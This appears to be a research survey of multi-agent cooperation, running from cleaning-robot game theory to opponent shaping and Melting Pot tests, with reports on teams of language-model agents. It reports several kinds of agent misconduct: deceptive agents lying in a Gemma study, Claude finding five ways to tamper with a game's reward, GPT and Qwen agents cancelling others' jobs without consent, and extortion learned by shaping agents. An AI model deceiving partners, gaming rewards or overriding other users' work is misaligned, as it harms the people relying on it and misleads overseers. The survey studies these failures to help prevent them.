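Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, tackle unequal shares by using the logarithm of each agent's expected return. Logarithms measure proportional changes, so losing 10 points counts for much more if an agent has 20 than if it has 100. With two agents, each one maximises

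log(own return) + α × log(other agent's return)

Here α is the weight on the other agent, and it has nothing to do with envy. Neither agent gains by abandoning mutual cooperation if

α ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

For the two cleaners, this threshold is about 0.26. Without the logarithms, it would be 14/26, or about 0.54. The fair objective needs less weight on the victim because the attack takes away 72% of the victim's points and raises the attacker's by only 39%.

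The threshold deals with greed but not fear, because a robot under attack would still have a reason to fight back even with α at 1, when both robots have the same objective. Two robots that fight expect 25 points each, while they expect 10 and 50 if the victim doesn't fight back. Fighting back lowers the total but raises the sum of the logarithms, because the split is more even.

Xu and colleagues trained groups of seven agents in Cleanup. With α at 1, groups using the fair objective ate about 120 apples a game, while groups that maximised the plain total ate about 40. Only two agents in the plain-total groups learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8. With their main algorithm, an α of 0.7 did best among the fair objectives and an α of 1 did worst, which is more evidence for partial sharing.

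These results are promising but preliminary. Training lasted 300,000 steps, compared with 18 million at each stage of Willis and colleagues' 2025 experiments, so the plain-total groups might have improved with more training. Xu and colleagues also have no proof that their algorithms settle on a stable outcome. The method needs an estimate of every agent's expected return and gives the most weight to agents that earn least, so a newcomer could get extra help by under-reporting what it earns. Measuring what it collects would be safer than relying on its reports.

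### Protecting agents outside the team

The delivery robot and the staff don't collect dirt, so a reward based on the cleaners' points gives them no protection. Alamdari and colleagues designed a reward for an agent that shares a space with others whose behaviour the designer can't control. The agent does its own task first, and the others use the space afterwards. When it finishes, it receives a bonus for the state it leaves behind:

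bonus = caring coefficient × expected future return of the others

The designer needs to estimate how well others could do from that state, but doesn't need to know exactly who they are. A list of possible users with a probability for each is enough. The bonus can use the average return across these users or the return of whoever would be worst off. Another version penalises the agent for making others worse off but gives it no credit for making them better off.

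In a simulated kitchen, an agent with an ordinary reward left the fridge open and spoiled the next agent's ingredients. With the bonus, it took one extra step to close the door. It also took two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen for an agent with a peanut allergy. An agent using an earlier method, which preserved only its own future abilities, didn't disinfect the kitchen because it had no allergy itself.

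The designer can also reward an agent for leaving others able to start their tasks, without estimating how much they would earn. In a mail-room test, an agent lost 1 point per step and had to leave a shared key in one of three places, accessible to 40%, 80% or 100% of the possible users. Its bonus was this percentage multiplied by a "caring coefficient". With a coefficient of 5, choosing the second place instead of the first raised the bonus from 2 to 4, enough to offset up to two extra steps. The agent chose the first place with a coefficient of 1, the second with 5 and the third with 25. A cleaning robot could learn in the same way to leave the charging point free at the end of its shift.

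Making an agent care more about others doesn't always improve the outcome. In a game about building boxes, an agent with a small caring coefficient returned a key that a second agent needed, which helped the second agent a lot at little loss to the first. With a larger coefficient, the first agent also carried materials for the second, and the average reward of the two fell. In another test, an agent that cared strongly about one neighbour's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

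A bonus given only at the end wouldn't prevent the attack in the two-cleaner example. The staff free the victim just as the 12-minute run ends, so the attack doesn't appear to harm the victim's future. The designer would also have to count what the rival earns during the run and set the caring coefficient above 0.54.

The method also assumes that the other agents have fixed policies. A selfish newcomer that can learn might find that a considerate robot always gives way, and take more and more room. The version that only penalises harm limits how much free help the newcomer can get, and the designer can set a separate caring coefficient for each agent. Choosing these coefficients is difficult when agents score on different scales. If the delivery robot earns 100 points per parcel and a cleaner earns 1 per patch of dirt, equal coefficients would make one parcel count as much as 100 patches.

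Alamdari and colleagues also warn that an agent might avoid finishing its task to escape a bad final score. They prove that an optimal agent will finish if it loses points at every step, future rewards count in full, and finishing is possible. A cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt doesn't meet the first condition, so it might keep cleaning to put off the penalty for the mess it has made for others.

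## What can make separately owned agents cooperate?

When robots belong to different owners, no single designer can set all their rewards, so each robot will cooperate only if cooperating raises its own return. Suppose two rival contractors each supply one of the cleaners, and the office pays them for the dirt their own robots collect. A contractor could base its robot's reward partly on the rival's points, but this would make the robot easier to exploit and probably lose the contractor money. A contractor has a better reason to keep its robot from attacking if an attack would lead to retaliation, a fine or the loss of a payment.

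### Retaliation over repeated rounds

A robot has more reason to keep the peace if it will meet the same rival again. In a single 12-minute round, a robot earns 36 points if both clean, 50 if it attacks a peaceful rival and 25 if both attack. Suppose the round repeats with no fixed end, and each robot cleans peacefully until the other attacks, then attacks in every round after that. An attack gains a robot 14 points now but loses it 11 points in every later round. If each round is worth δ times as much as the one before, keeping the peace is at least as good as attacking when

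14 ≤ 11 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …)

This is true when δ is at least 14/25, or 0.56. δ also includes the chance that there will be another round. If a robot values a reward in the next round at 0.9 of the same reward now, but there is only a 60% chance that both contractors will still be there, δ is 0.54 and attacking is the better choice. If the end date is known, the threat of retaliation no longer prevents attacks at all. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both robots attack in it. Since they will attack in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

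Patience makes a robot more likely to attack within a round but less likely to attack when rounds repeat. Within a round, the benefit of an attack comes only later, but over many rounds the gain comes first and the retaliation later. If rounds follow each other without a break and the robot discounts rewards minute by minute, attacking is worthwhile despite permanent retaliation when the discount factor per minute is between about 0.81 and 0.93. A less patient robot won't give up 2 minutes of cleaning to attack, while a more patient one would lose too much in later fights. Making a short-sighted robot slightly more patient could therefore make it more likely to attack.

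Permanent retaliation also works badly when robots make mistakes. If each robot has a 5% chance per round of pinning the other by accident, cooperation lasts about 10 rounds on average. Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It can also sustain cooperation here when δ is at least 0.56. But after one accident, two tit-for-tat robots take turns attacking each other and average 30 points a round instead of 36.

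A robot that matches its rival's level of cooperation must first estimate that level, which is hard to do from a series of small movements. Wang and colleagues trained one cooperative policy and one selfish policy, then mixed their action probabilities to create policies in between. They also trained a neural network to estimate another agent's degree of cooperation from its recent behaviour. Their agent then acted slightly more cooperatively than it estimated the other agent to be. In Gathering and a similar two-player game, it cooperated with cooperative agents and avoided exploitation by selfish ones.

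### Fines and the problem of enforcement

A fine deters a robot from attacking a peaceful rival if

fine × chance of detection > 14

The fine must therefore exceed 14 points if the office detects every attack, 28 if it detects half of them, and 140 if it detects one in ten. A fine of 140 is nearly four times what a peaceful robot earns in a round, and a small contractor might be unable to pay it. Better detection allows smaller fines, but the office has to pay for cameras or investigators.

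If the robots do the punishing themselves, each would prefer to leave it to the others. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, call this a second-order social dilemma. In their example with ten agents, a contributor gives up 1 point to add 3 to a shared pot, and a defector takes an equal share without contributing. A punisher contributes and also gives up 0.35 points for each defector it fines 2 points. With two defectors, a punisher earns 0.70 points less than a contributor that doesn't punish.

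Dong and colleagues calculated how independent learners would change their behaviour in this game. Ordinary contributors replaced punishers, and cooperation then collapsed from every starting mix. Cooperation could last if punishers also fined contributors that failed to punish, or if a rule pushed contributors and punishers towards whichever of the two was more common. They extended the second idea to longer games and reported stable cooperation in providing public goods and in sharing a limited resource. The rule resembles a social norm because agents that act alike also come to punish alike. But the researchers imposed it, and a contractor who could save money by not punishing would have a reason to leave it out.

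Agents can also misuse a punishment to remove rivals. In the version of Cleanup that Gallego used, a beam that takes 50 points from its target also removes the target from the game for 25 steps. An agent could use it to punish a free-rider or to have more apples to itself. The office would have the same problem if its staff locked up any robot that another robot reported as dangerous. If a cleaner was locked up for 10 minutes, a false report would gain its rival 20 points, which is more than the 14 from a real attack. A fine paid to the office is safer because it doesn't give the accuser extra dirt to collect.

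### Reputation

Reputation can discourage selfish behaviour without a formal fine, but only if others can recognise an agent and respond to its record. In their Cleanup study with human players, Hughes and colleagues also trained agents with an added reward for reputation. An agent lost reward for cleaning less than the group average and, to a lesser extent, for cleaning much more than the others. Like the people, these agents cooperated only when they could identify each other. Both the people and the agents shared the work by taking turns.

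The researchers built the concern for reputation into the reward, so the experiment doesn't show that selfish agents would develop it. A contractor would have a reason to add this concern to its robots' reward if the office renewed contracts only for robots with few complaints. The contractor would have much less reason if it could rename a badly behaved robot and send it back the next day.

### Paying other agents

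An agent can also pay others to cooperate. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second neural network that decides how much reward to give each of the others, based on what they do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own points plus the payments it received.
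3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments to increase its own points in the second episode, minus a penalty for what it paid in the first.

The second episode is needed because a payment changes what the recipient learns, which usually affects its behaviour only in later episodes. An ordinary learner that treats paying as just another action registers the loss immediately but may never connect the payment with the later benefit.

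Yang and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to cooperate by rewarding each other in a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and moving to the lever loses that agent 1 point. The best possible total for two agents is 9. Pairs that learned to reward each other came close to that total over 20 runs, while ordinary learners ended with a negative total. Ordinary learners with an extra action for giving rewards sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely.

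In a two-player version of Cleanup where agents could reward each other, one agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Together they collected nearly as many apples as agents trained centrally to maximise the total. Late in training, however, the agent collecting apples also rewarded cleaning shots that missed the waste.

When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated while the paying agent defected. Before payments, each player in this game gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 0. A payment just above 1 therefore makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. With a payment of 1.1, the cooperator ends up with −1.9 and the defector with −1.1. Both do better than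 if both had defected, but the paying agent gets most of the gain.

Payments can also reward threats. In the two-cleaner example, an attacker gains 14 points and its victim loses 26, so both would prefer that the victim pay the attacker 20 points not to attack. A contractor could then earn a steady income by keeping its robot dangerous. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others. They also assume that a recipient can't refuse a payment.

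### Binding contracts

A binding contract can remove the motive to attack by making the attacker compensate its victim. Suppose both contractors agree that an attacking robot must transfer 16 points to the other robot. If both attack, the transfers cancel out.

| Points for this robot | The other cleans | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| This robot cleans | 36 | 26 |
| This robot attacks | 34 | 25 |

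Under the contract, each robot does better by cleaning, whatever the other does. Both contractors have a reason to sign, because without it they would expect a fight and 25 points each.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proved a general version of this result in *Get It in Writing*. One agent proposes a contract, which sets payments between agents according to what happens in the game. If any other agent rejects it, they all play the original game. If the range of possible contracts is wide enough and every agent can observe the full state of the game, every stable outcome maximises the total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its policy alone at any point in the game.

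The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents will accept any contract that gives them at least what they would get without one, and the proposer keeps the rest, so it does best when the total is as large as possible. In the two-cleaner example, the proposer could add a signing fee of 11 points. The contract would still prevent the fight, but the other contractor would end up with 25 points, the same as without a contract, while the proposer would take the entire gain and end up with 47.

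Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight learning agents. In Cleanup, the agents could agree to give up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, an agent that took an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby gave points to the rest of the group. In a traffic game, an ambulance could give cars points to let it through, since they otherwise had no reason to accept the delay.

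Good contracts were difficult to find with standard training in the harder games, so the researchers first trained agents under random contracts to learn the value of each contract, then trained them to propose and accept contracts. With this method, groups in Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game almost always earned at least as much as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was so much room that selfish training worked best.

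These results assume perfect enforcement. The program running the game changes the agents' rewards automatically, so no agent can break a contract or dispute what happened. Real contractors would need a trusted record of which robot attacked and a way to collect the money. The theorem also assumes that only one agent can propose a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues show that if two or more can, stable outcomes may no longer maximise the total reward.

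### Influencing how others learn

An agent can change how others behave without paying them. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents an extra reward for influencing others' actions. The reward grows with the difference between what another agent is likely to do after the influencer's action and what it would do on average if the influencer had acted differently. Groups with this reward collected more apples in Cleanup and Harvest. In one case, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so others could learn from its movements where to find food. But influence need not be cooperative, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a robot can strongly influence others by blocking a doorway.

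Opponent shaping pursues a narrower kind of influence. An agent takes account of how its behaviour changes what others learn, and steers their learning to its own advantage. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its return against the other agent's present policy. A LOLA agent improves its return against the policy that the other will have after its next learning step. If each policy has one adjustable number, θ₁ or θ₂, and the agents' expected returns are V₁ and V₂, the first agent's update is

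θ₁ ← θ₁ + α (∂V₁/∂θ₁) + αη (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here α is the first agent's step size and η is the other agent's. The term with α alone is the ordinary learning update. The last term multiplies how much the first agent would gain from a change in the other's policy by how much the first agent can affect the direction of the other's learning.

In a single round between the two cleaners, the last term has almost no effect. Suppose both robots start with a probability θ of 0.5 of cleaning peacefully. Ordinary learning pushes each robot towards attacking with a slope of −14.5, and with η at 0.01, shaping adds only about 0.26 in the other direction. Shaping adds so little because the rival gains about the same from attacking, either 14 or 15 points, whether this robot attacks or cleans peacefully. In repeated rounds, a robot can respond to what its rival did last time, so it has much more influence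 on whether the rival learns to attack.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents played consistently with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. In a separate comparison, they measured the average score per round for each pairing:

| This agent | Against an ordinary learner | Against a LOLA agent |
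|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An owner choosing between these two methods would do better with LOLA whichever the other owner chose. This is the kind of evidence needed for separately owned agents, though it covers only one simple game. A more complicated version of LOLA, which assumed the other agent was also using LOLA, did no better than the original against a LOLA agent.

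LOLA was less reliable in the Coin Game, where an agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is that other agent's colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while ordinary learners took coins of either colour. These LOLA agents could see each other's policy parameters, which competing contractors would probably keep secret. When the agents had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

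### When shaping becomes extortion

LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives a similar explanation for why LOLA sometimes fails, and adds a part of the calculation that LOLA left out.

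An agent that can shape another's learning may also use this ability to extort it. Suppose one cleaning robot attacks its rival in 40% of rounds and responds to any counterattack by fighting in every later round. Over many rounds, a rival that gives in averages 25.6 points, and one that fights back averages 25. A rival that learns only from its own score will eventually give in, and the extorting robot then averages 41.6. If both robots try this, they fight and get 25 each.

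Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied when shaping leads to extortion and when to cooperation. Their learning-aware agents observe many episodes in a row, as ordinary learners update their policies between episodes. An ordinary learner usually plays many games in parallel and learns from all of them together, so what happens in one game can affect its behaviour in every later game. The new method credits an action for these later effects. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't need access to the other agent's policy or learning rule.

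The outcome in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the training partners:

- Agents trained only with ordinary learners learned to extort them. They first led the learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end.
- Agents trained only with other learning-aware agents ended up defecting.
- Agents trained with both kinds learned to cooperate with other learning-aware agents, while still extorting ordinary learners. They had to work out from behaviour which kind they were facing.

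Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent playing with ordinary learners can learn how its actions change what they do later, which gives it a way out of mutual defection. Other learning-aware agents resist extortion, which makes cooperation more rewarding. Agents trained only with each other never see another agent learn between episodes, so they get no evidence that retaliation can change its behaviour.

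This also helps explain why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but tried to extort each other and both scored badly when they looked many steps ahead.

Agents trained with both kinds of partner also cooperated in a two-player version of Cleanup where players could temporarily freeze each other. They froze each other less often and divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods. When its partners were all ordinary learners, a learning-aware agent got its partner to do much more of the cleaning. The partner still earned more than it did with agents trained by the earlier methods, so an exploited agent can be better off than in an open conflict.

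Shaping affects only agents that keep learning. A cleaner with a fixed policy won't learn to give in, however often its rival attacks. But if the manufacturer retrains its robots every month on data from customers' buildings, a rival could gradually influence the whole fleet.

### Messages between language models

Messages can help agents recover from a misunderstanding, but they can also help a deceptive agent exploit the others. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested copies of Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They told some copies to be benevolent and others to deceive, and gave the rest no instructions beyond the game itself. In each of 30 rounds, an agent's choice had a 10% chance of being flipped, so an apparent betrayal could be an accident.

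In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without special instructions were more forgiving when they could exchange messages. After both agents had defected, the chance that such an agent would return to cooperating rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them. An agent could say that it wanted to cooperate again, much as the Claude agents in Anthropic's programming conflict used messages to arrange truces. Agents without special instructions broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84%. The deceptive agents gained little from lying because their partners could defect in response.

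Lying worked much better in a four-player game based on Cleanup. The table shows the average score per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

| The other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| No special instruction | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| No special instruction | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

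When the agents could send messages, the deceptive agent's lead over the others was about three and a half times as large as without messages. It claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more than they did without messages. The others could see a record of everyone's past actions, but this was of little use because they couldn't fine the deceptive agent or keep it away from the apples.

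This also weakens Jaques and colleagues' argument that influential messages should be useful to the listener because a listener can ignore any that don't help it. The cleaners kept cooperating even though the messages helped the deceptive agent at their expense. But Jaques and colleagues' listeners learned from their rewards, while the Gemma agents did not update between rounds and might have stopped trusting the deceiver if they had. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested only one fairly small model and told some copies to deceive, so the study doesn't show how often language models would lie without being told to.

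### Programs that cooperate

Language models can also write programs that make a whole group cooperate. Gallego had models write programs for Cleanup. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs, the ten agents earned a total of 1.79 points per step when the model received only the average reward between attempts, and 2.75 when it also received measures such as equality. A low average can mean that too few agents are cleaning or that too many are, and the extra measures help distinguish the two cases.

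In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the process itself. Opus rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper functions for a second model, which wrote the agents' programs. The group's score in Cleanup rose from 1.93 to about 3.2 points per step with Gemini as the second model, and from 0.86 to about 3.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The programs shared the work differently depending on what the researcher asked for. When Claude Opus aimed for the highest total, the equality score with Gemini was 0.55. When it aimed to raise the lowest individual return, that return rose from below −80 to 290 points and equality reached 0.98, while the total fell by only about 1%. The programs did this by rotating the cleaning based on each agent's number and the time.

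Like the earlier ones for Gathering, these programs don't show that selfish owners would cooperate, because all ten agents run one program that is judged by the group's results. Gallego states that this is joint optimisation, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. A contractor could delete the line that sends its own robot to clean and leave the rest unchanged. As long as the others kept cleaning, its robot would gain just as a shirking robot does in the corridor example.

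A better test would give each owner a separate model that could rewrite only that owner's program, and check whether any owner could gain by abandoning the shared plan. The programs could include retaliation, or the owners could sign a contract to run the same published code, but they would still need to check what each robot was running. In a separate test, Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five ways a program could tamper with the game. Some raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measures of cooperation, so a good score alone wouldn't prove that a program was keeping to the agreement.

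## Does learned cooperation survive new partners?

Cooperation that agents learn together can break down when their partners change. In OpenSocialJax, Claude's agents kept an orchard alive much longer with copies of themselves than in a mixed team. *Melting Pot 2.0* warns that agents trained together may seem to improve when they are only adapting more closely to each other's habits. This is a kind of overfitting, or learning details of the training situation that don't hold elsewhere.

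Suppose a manufacturer trains a fleet of cleaners in a simulator, and they learn to leave the charger when another robot stops a metre away. Every robot in the simulator does this, so none ever has to deal with one that stays put. In a real office, another maker's cleaner treats the waiting robot as an obstacle and carries on charging. The waiting robot might stand there until its battery runs out, or it might push the other robot. Its training did nothing to discourage either response.

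A fleet may also be peaceful only because its members retaliate. A robot from this fleet could gain 14 points in every round by attacking another maker's cleaner that never fights back. If the robot can recognise such a partner, or keeps learning after installation, its good record in the simulator is weak evidence of how it will behave.

### How the Melting Pot test works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* explains the need for tests among strangers with the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The test has four steps:

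1. The designer trains a population of agents in a game. The designer can use the game without limit but never trains the agents with the partners from the test.
2. The testers fill some of the places in the game with agents drawn at random from this population. They fill the rest with background agents, which they have trained separately to behave in a particular way, such as cleaning the river only when others clean.
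3. The agents play, and the tested agents do not learn any further.
4. The score is the average return of the tested agents. It leaves out the background agents.

The testers then rescale the score, usually so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and an agent trained directly against those background agents gets 1.

In some tests the trained agents are the majority, and in others they join a larger group of strangers. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of a single trained agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. This reveals which populations rely on specialists. Suppose one robot in a population of five does all the cleaning. If the testers draw three robots independently, there is about a 51% chance that none is the cleaner.

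The original *Melting Pot* had 21 games and about 85 tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* expanded this to more than 50 games and 250 tests. In the original, some agents trained on the group's average reward did about as well in training as self-interested agents, but scored close to random among strangers. They had only met cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, however, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random.

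Trained agents can be worse partners than untrained ones. In one cooking test in *Melting Pot 2.0*, an agent that acted at random scored higher than every trained agent. The background agents were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered.

### What won the contest

A high score with new partners doesn't mean that an agent treats them well. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that attracted more than 600 participants. In the final, 23 teams entered agents for four games, and the organisers tested the agents in 51 situations that the teams hadn't seen. Eight teams beat the best of the standard learning algorithms from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

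The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of using learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules. In Territory: Rooms, players claim walls for reward and cannot return once removed from the game. The team's agents began by turning around and firing the beam that claims walls, and they treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as an outsider. Later they broke through walls, tried to shoot the outsiders and took over their territory.

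In Clean Up, the winner's agents lined up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the water became cleaners. Each cleaner switched to eating apples if it saw enough other players in the water, so outsiders could end up doing the cleaning. The appendix also describes a test in which background agents would clean once a tested agent had started. The tested agents started cleaning, then left it to the others and ate apples for the rest of the game.

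Other leading teams had similar aims. One rewarded its agents in Territory: Rooms with 1 point for killing another agent and 0.75 for capturing a wall. Another thought the ideal strategy in a Prisoner's Dilemma game was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against everyone else, but it trained its agents simply to cooperate because they couldn't easily tell teammates from other agents.

These strategies scored well because the main score excludes the background agents' returns. Testers can measure those returns separately, and the original Melting Pot paper recommends doing so before practical use. Without that check, a robot maker could win a similar contest with a fleet whose robots recognise each other and trap other makers' robots.

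*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the contest by labelling which of seven kinds of cooperation each test required. The top entries did especially well in tests that required none of them. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at returning favours and following conventions. The labels are a weakness because some kinds of cooperation were needed in only a few tests, but the result fits what the winning programs did.

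### Does more varied training help?

More varied training helps agents cope with new surroundings, but its effect on how they cope with new partners depends on the game. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested both kinds of variety in four games:

- HarvestPatch, in which six agents share apples that they can use up
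- Traffic Navigation, in which eight agents cross narrow spaces without colliding
- Overcooked, in which two agents cook together for a shared reward
- Capture the Flag, in which two teams of two compete

The researchers varied the surroundings by training agents on between 1 and 10,000 maps, then tested them on 100 new ones. Agents trained on more maps did better on the new maps in all four games. With about 1,000 training maps, agents did almost as well on new maps as on familiar ones. The extra variety sometimes made agents slightly worse on the maps they had trained on.

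To vary the partners, the researchers trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents on a single map, and up to 16 in Capture the Flag. They then mixed agents from different populations. They measured a population's variety as the chance that two of its agents would choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied in every game.

This variety improved results in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. In Capture the Flag, the Elo rating, a skill measure also used in chess, rose from 751 for agents that had trained only with themselves to 1,145 for agents from populations of 16. With that difference, the higher-rated side should win about 91% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement came from adding a second agent to the population.

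However, larger populations made no significant difference in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation. This is discouraging for cleaning robots, because these two games are the closest to sharing batteries and corridors. But all the agents in a population had the same kind of reward, so even a population of eight may not have included a very aggressive partner. Meulemans and colleagues got a clearer benefit when they trained agents with two different kinds of learner. A robot maker would probably gain more from choosing partners whose behaviour differs in important ways than from adding more partners.

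### Good agents in careless teams

A language model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team, even if every teammate is a copy of it with the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

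The agents couldn't meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even if the program had treated only 27 patients, all with sepsis, the average cost would have been $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models ranged from 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that a model is safe in teams generally.

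Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

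| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Name one programmer as safety lead | 26 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15 |
| Do both | 32 |

Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably close the gap. The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The document seems to have made agents more cautious, but it didn't make them test more. Doing both worked best overall, though in the recommender task it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

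The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The behaviours were also labelled by another Claude model that had already been given the outcome of each run. The experiment is still useful for a cleaning fleet because it shows how safety can become a public good that agents leave to each other. If each robot is responsible only for its own rooms, all of them may pass a blocked fire exit without reporting it.

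### One agent each, or one for everyone?

Giving each user a separate agent can also lower the group's results. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator serving all the users, who had different goals but drew on the same resource. The study used five models and 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement. The table gives results for two of the models when the separate agents could exchange messages.

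| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a program: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

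In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator met one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

With the computing budget, many separate agents did nothing in larger groups. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5.

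Runs with this interference usually had a higher total score than runs of the same scenario without it. An operator who looked only at the total might therefore prefer the agents that cancel other people's work. The counts are approximate, because a Claude model judged whether an agent had consented and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human judgements.

No single remedy worked everywhere. A team lead improved the results for the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group orders worked about as well as a plain retry. A check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages worked better for group orders, rescuing 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for a plain retry. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the result for Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, higher than the result with a coordinator. Rival cleaning contractors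 may not agree on a lead, but an office could build a similar check into its charging point.

### A test plan for a cleaning fleet

An office could test a new cleaning robot in a simulator before letting it work beside other robots. The plan below uses the two-cleaner example, with 12-minute rounds.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Dirt | 4, 6, 8 or 12 units a minute |
| Time to free a pinned robot | 1, 5 or 10 minutes |
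| Partner | A copy, an unfamiliar peaceful cleaner, a selfish one, an aggressive one, or one that stands still |

The selfish partner stays on the charging point when its battery is full but never attacks. The aggressive partner tries to pin the tested robot whenever it can. The manufacturer shouldn't see these partners in advance, or it could write rules for them, as the contest winner did for each game. Further tests should place one tested robot with three strangers, and three tested robots with one stranger to check whether the fleet gangs up on outsiders.

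Running 100 rounds of each of the 60 combinations would take 6,000 rounds, or 1,200 hours of simulated cleaning. Against a peaceful partner, attacking increases a robot's score in five of the 12 combinations of dirt and outage length. These are 4 or 6 units of dirt when freeing a robot takes 5 or 10 minutes, and 8 units when it takes 10 minutes. Attacks in the other seven would suggest that the robot has learned a harmful habit that doesn't increase its own score.

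The office should record three results for every combination:

- Total output is the dirt that all the robots collect, including the partner.
- The worst-off agent's result is the lowest score of any robot, both on average and in the worst single round.
- Harm per hour is the number of minutes for which the tested robot puts others out of action in each hour of running.

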